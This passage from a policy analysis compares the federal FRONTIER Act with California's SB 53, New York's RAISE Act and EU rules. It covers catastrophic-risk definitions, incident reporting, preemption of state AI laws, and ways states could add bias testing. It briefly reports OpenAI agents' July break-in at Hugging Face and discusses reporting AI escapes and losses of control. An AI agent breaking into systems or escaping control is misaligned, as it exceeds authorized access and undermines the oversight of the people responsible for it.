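Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill keeps California's thresholds for casualties and property damage, its single-incident condition and its exclusions, but makes three important changes.

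The bill adds cyber weapons to the weapons category, so an attack that people direct at every stage could count if the model gave help with a cyber weapon that wasn't publicly available. Such an attack could not count under state law.

Unlike SB 53, the bill also has a comma before "arising from a single incident". The comma indicates that the single-incident condition applies to deaths as well as property damage, so 60 separate suicides would be even less likely to qualify.

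The list of critical safety incidents is also wider than the states'. A developer would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. So OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face.

The table applies the three approaches to some of the earlier examples and asks whether a developer would have to assess the risk beforehand.

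| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical weapon seriously injures 51 people | Yes | Yes, if the model's help wasn't publicly available | Yes, a named risk |
| Criminals direct a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage | Probably not | Yes, if the model helped with a cyber weapon in that way | Yes, a named risk |
| An autonomous scam takes $4,000 from each of 300,000 people | Depends on how a court counts incidents | The same | If the provider finds the risk systemic |
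| 60 people die by suicide after separate chatbot conversations | No, on the shared reading | No | If the provider finds the risk systemic |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 40,000 people | No | No | If the provider finds the risk systemic |
| A chatbot slants its answers on two parties' tax plans | No | No | Possibly, as manipulation or a risk to democracy |

The FRONTIER Act therefore covers more sudden disasters than the state laws do, but no more societal harms. It also covers some companies that the state laws don't, because it counts a frontier developer as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up that spent heavily before earning much could be subject to the main duties under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

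#### Heavier powers make a narrow definition more reasonable

The FRONTIER Act would go much further than SB 53, which makes companies follow their own frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Every large developer would need an annual audit, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough.

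The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to 10 years in prison.

If "catastrophic risk" included political manipulation, an administration could try to take a chatbot off the market because of what it told voters about that administration. A duty to publish test results would not create that danger. A legislature could therefore sensibly require companies to measure more harms than it lets officials use to stop a model.

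Under the bill's standard, independent reviewers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model helps doctors, marks down Black job applicants and carries a tiny risk of helping someone make a weapon. The reviewers would weigh the help to doctors against the weapons risk, but the discrimination has no clear place unless they count it as a reduction in benefits.

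### Whether a wider state duty would survive federal law

Congress has considered several forms of preemption, which would affect a wider state duty very differently. The table uses two example requirements for developers: to test models for hiring bias before release, and to publish figures on adults' emotional dependence afterwards.

| Proposal | What it would displace | Bias tests before release | Dependence figures after release |
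|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | State laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Probably fall | Probably survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | New state duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Probably survive | Probably survive |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | State laws less protective than the federal one | Survive if they count as more protective | The same |
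| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, in wording not yet public | Unclear | Unclear |

#### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft would have displaced state rules on how companies develop models and kept those on use or deployment, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A state requirement to test a model for hiring bias before release would count as a rule on development, even though hiring bias is not a catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace, which confirmed that the clause went beyond catastrophic risk.

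*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft preserved state authority over activities at or after deployment. A state could therefore have required a company to measure harm to its users once they were using a model, but not to look for that harm before release.

#### The July text

The FRONTIER Act instead divides authority mainly by subject. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, or incident reporting. The bill defines catastrophic risk for this purpose too, so a state law on hiring bias wouldn't be barred just because the state called that bias catastrophic.

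As a result, California could lose its existing duties on weapons and cyberattacks but keep a new one on discrimination. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. California could argue that its existing duties aren't "new", but courts might read the word to mean any duty that federal law doesn't impose.

The bill lists four kinds of state rule that it leaves alone:

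- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules on the use or deployment of AI by deployers and users;
- rules protecting children from harm caused by AI;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

Rules on use are protected only if they don't impose substantive duties on developers about a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A developer could argue from this condition that Congress meant to keep states out of model testing altogether. A state's best reply is that the condition limits an exception and doesn't create a new prohibition. If bias testing falls outside the three forbidden areas, the state doesn't need the exception.

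Incident-reporting requirements are more exposed to federal preemption, because the bill's description of them covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting these to catastrophic ones. If California required OpenAI to report clusters of suicidal conversations among adults, OpenAI could argue that these were safety incidents, which only Congress could make it report. A requirement to report regular statistics on all users would be easier to defend. California's Adam's Law, which requires assessments of harm to children, should fit the exception for protecting minors.

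The preemption clause also covers far more companies than the federal duties, which apply only to frontier developers. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except those who only deploy one. Unlike the June draft, the July text sets no end date for preemption.

#### The November outline

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced this clause with what she called "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

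A state law that required everything in the federal FRONTIER Act and added bias tests would seem more protective. SB 53 is harder to compare. If California added discrimination to it, the law would cover more harms than the federal act but still require fewer incident reports and no audits. If judges compared the laws provision by provision, California might keep the bias tests but lose its list of incidents. Comparing each law as a whole would require them to decide whether a bias test is more protective than an audit.

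Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make that decision. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by saying that states may add to any federal duty and cover harms the federal law doesn't mention.

#### The prospects for any of them

Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering requiring developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would also override state AI laws. Even if the federal duty covered only catastrophes, a broad override could displace a state duty that covers more harms, and then nobody would have to assess those other harms.

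None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan's version, but they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump.

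The CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general, so it cannot be used to judge the cost of adding one bias test to documents that a few very large companies already write.

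### How California could widen its law

SB 53's yearly review of its definitions won't lead directly to a wider duty, because it concerns which developers must comply. Lowering the computing threshold, for example, would bring in more developers, but each would still assess the same few dangers. Under the text in AGORA, the Department of Technology must consider scientific evidence, outside opinion and how easily others can verify which companies the law covers. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

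The Legislature would have to change the definition itself, and the obvious small amendments would still exclude some harms. Deleting the single-incident condition would cover the automated scam, but not the 60 suicides or the biased hiring tool, because neither involves the listed conduct. Adding encouragement of suicide to the list while keeping the condition wouldn't cover the suicides either, because they would still come from separate conversations rather than a single incident.

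A separate duty, as in Utah's bill, would work better. California could keep its definition of "catastrophic risk" and add a section requiring large frontier developers to run specified tests, such as scoring identical résumés under different names, and publish the results. This would avoid a dispute over whether hiring bias is a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, it would also keep the new duty separate from the parts of SB 53 most likely to be overridden.

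The European experience supports naming the tests in the law. If the law only told companies to consider effects on society, each company would decide whether discrimination was serious enough to examine, and the companies' published frameworks give little reason to expect that they would examine it.

### What New York's office could do without the legislature

New York has more flexibility because DIGIT can use the annual report it must publish from January 2028 to recommend updates to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

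The act also lets DIGIT "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. Examples in the text published by the New York State Senate include requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to report escapes that injured nobody would easily meet those conditions, because an escape is evidence about catastrophic risk.

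A requirement to report the results of bias tests would be harder to justify under this power. DIGIT could argue that "safety and transparency" is a broad phrase that the legislature did not limit to catastrophes. A developer would answer that the act's findings concern catastrophic risk, and that an office can't use a reporting rule to rewrite the definition. It might add that permission to "consider" a requirement isn't clearly permission to impose one, although DIGIT also has a general power to make rules. The developer probably has the stronger argument on bias, and DIGIT on harmless escapes.

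DIGIT could also gather some of the evidence itself. Its annual report may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The new research centre at Binghamton University could run résumé and persuasion tests on models that anyone can buy access to, and DIGIT could publish the results without placing a new duty on developers. DIGIT would still need the companies' help to study their heaviest users.
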